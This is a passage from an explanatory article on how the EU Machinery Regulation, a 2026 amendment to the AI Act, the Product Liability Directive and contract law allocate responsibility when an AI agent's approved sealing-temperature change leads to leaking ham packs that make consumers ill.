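The definition leaves a gap, because a change can increase a risk without requiring any of the listed measures. If an agent triggers more jams and people reach into the machine more often, but the existing guards are still adequate, the firm does not become the manufacturer.

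A factory can also be a manufacturer from the start. Article 3(18) defines manufacturers to include firms that build machines for their own use, and Article 3(1) counts several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. If the ham firm bought a slicer, a sealer and a packing robot and connected them itself, it could be the manufacturer of the whole line.

### The 2026 change to AI rules for machines

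The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. One type is a safety component, or a complete product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. A maker of safety systems that learn would therefore have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, changes this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. These acts must apply by August 2, 2028.

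The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity (Chapter III, Section 2). They must also reflect the Act's rules on the manufacturer's quality management (Article 17), retention of logs (Article 19), monitoring of systems after sale (Article 72) and reporting of serious incidents (Article 73).

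From January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, learning safety systems have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, including the outside assessment. Manufacturers may use European standards written for the AI Act as evidence that they meet the requirements on high-risk AI. The move doesn't delay these requirements if the Commission is on time, because the 2026 regulation also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products to August 2, 2028. If the Commission is late, however, the AI Act's rules won't apply in the meantime.

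The new requirements will probably cover few factory agents. The European Union now specifies that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The preamble excludes systems that only optimise performance or deal with "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". A component can still count as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, but the AI Act treats it as high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment, which the agent on the ham line does not need.

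Under the amended Article 4 of the AI Act, the firm and the agent's supplier must still take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate or use the system. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, so the engineer who approved 140°C might have had a short course on the agent but not known to ask about seal strength.

### For and against separate rules for machinery

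Machine builders oppose double regulation because of its cost. A builder whose machine uses a learning camera to protect people would have had to show under two laws that the same camera was safe. About 98 percent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union, and a small builder has fewer people to do the paperwork. Machinery law also already has rules for machines that learn. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should now, in principle, no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine.

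However, the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to combine some of this work, such as risk management and quality management, with their work under product law. The European Union was more cautious with product laws that remain in Section A, where the Commission may limit AI Act requirements only if the product law already gives equivalent or better protection. For machinery, lawmakers removed the AI Act's requirements before anyone had written their replacements. EUROGIP points out that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

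Trade unions have a further reason to object, because Article 26 of the AI Act no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery. It requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article isn't among those the Commission must reflect in the delegated acts. The Machinery Regulation puts its duties mainly on those who make and sell machines, so the Commission may find it hard to add duties for the employers who use them. National labour law may still give works councils a say. But the omission matters for the division of responsibility, because a manufacturer that designs a stop button can't give operators the authority to press it when the line is behind schedule.

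### Who must compensate an injured consumer

The people who fall ill from the ham can rely on the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that first reach the market or enter service from that date. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the original wording, "after 9 December 2026", but a correction in May 2026 made the start one day earlier.

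Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires (Article 7). If a bad seal lets harmful bacteria grow in ham before its use-by date, the ham is almost certainly defective.

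The ham firm is liable as the manufacturer. If the ham carries a supermarket's own brand, the supermarket also counts as a manufacturer, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. For products from outside the EU, the importer is liable as well. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, another seller becomes liable if it is asked to name one, or its own supplier, and fails to do so within a month.

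A person who has eaten the ham and thrown away the tray would struggle to prove that the seal leaked. Under the directive's preamble, a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could help a great deal in the example, where 98 percent of the packs don't leak. A court can also order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's log and the engineer's approval. If the firm doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the firm proves otherwise.

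### Why the firm can't blame its agent

The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone at the ham firm made a mistake, so arguing that the agent chose the temperature would be a weak defence for the firm. It makes no difference whether the agent, the engineer or a fixed program set the plate to 140°C.

The firm also cannot reduce its liability by blaming the agent's supplier. Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the compensation. Article 15 also prevents the firm from limiting this liability by contract.

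Under Article 11, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product left its control, but these packs had weak seals when they left the factory. In most circumstances, it can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A simple pressure test would have revealed the leaks, so this defence would fail too. The engineer isn't liable under the directive, which applies to businesses that make or supply products, though the approval could have consequences under employment law.

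### Could the consumer sue the agent's supplier?

The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI that customers use through the cloud. It treats the software's developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for defects the software causes.

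The consumer would find it harder to claim against the agent's supplier than against the ham firm. Article 8 makes the maker of a defective component liable, but the agent is connected to the sealing machine and isn't part of the pack. The consumer could instead argue that the agent is a defective product in its own right and caused the illness. The preamble includes a comparable example, a faulty design file for a 3D-printed object that causes harm. Under the preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm it causes. But the supplier could reply that the agent only made a proposal and the firm should have tested the seals.

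The start date also applies to each product separately. Packs made in January 2027 fall under the new directive even if the agent is older. If the agent was in use before December 9, 2026, a claim that the agent itself was defective would generally fall under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

### The firm's own claim against the supplier

The ham firm also loses money because it has to recall the packs, scrap its stock and compensate supermarkets. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help it recover these losses, since the directive entitles only natural persons to compensation, and even they can't claim for a purely financial loss. The firm has to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier and on national law, which the directive leaves unchanged.

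A contract can limit this claim. Suppose the recall costs €200,000 and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fee of €40,000. If the limit is valid under national law, the firm bears at least €160,000, even if it proves that the agent's advice was bad. Article 15 doesn't help the firm, because it protects only the injured person.

The engineer's approval made no difference to the consumer's claim, but it could decide the firm's claim against the supplier. If the contract makes the firm responsible for every change it approves, the supplier may owe nothing. The firm could reply that the approval request showed pictures of wrinkled film but left out the effect on seal strength. A buyer would do better to specify beforehand what evidence the agent must show, how the supplier tests it, and who pays if an approved change turns out to be wrong.

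If the firm compensates people who fell ill, Article 14 lets it seek a contribution from any other business that is liable under the directive for the same damage. The supplier is liable under the directive only if the agent itself was defective. Otherwise the firm again depends on the contract or other national law.

### What each law means for the ham

The table shows how the laws and contracts affect each party if the firm bought the sealing machine and the agent separately and the machine worked as designed.

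| Party | Machinery Regulation | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine builder | Must make the sealing machine safe | No high-risk duties | Not liable, as the machine wasn't defective | Owes the firm the machine it promised |
| Agent's supplier | No duties while the agent has no safety function | Must support staff AI literacy | Liable only if the agent was defective | Liable to the firm as the contract provides |
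| Ham firm | Maker's duties if it built the line or substantially modified it | Must support staff AI literacy | Liable to people who fall ill | Liable to the supermarket for bad packs |
| Engineer | No duties | No duties | Not liable | Answers to the firm as an employee |
| Supermarket | No duties | No duties for this agent | Liable for its own brand, or if it can't name a supplier | Liable to customers for bad packs |

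None of the three laws sets a standard for ordinary product quality. The Machinery Regulation comes closest in section 2.1 of Annex III, which requires food machinery to avoid "any risk of infection, sickness or contagion". But that section's detailed rules cover things such as cleanable surfaces, insects and lubricants. The sealing machine could meet all of them and hold exactly the temperature the engineer approved. The 2026 amendments leave purely quality-related AI outside the definition of a safety function.

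The Product Liability Directive applies if a pack makes someone ill. It covers products that are unsafe, rather than merely unfit for use, and doesn't compensate people for the defective product itself. Someone who finds dry ham and throws it away has no claim under any of the three laws, but can ask the supermarket for a refund under the contract of sale. If a pack costs €3 and all 384 buyers get refunds, the total is €1,152, which may be too little to prompt anyone to trace the leaks back to the agent's change.
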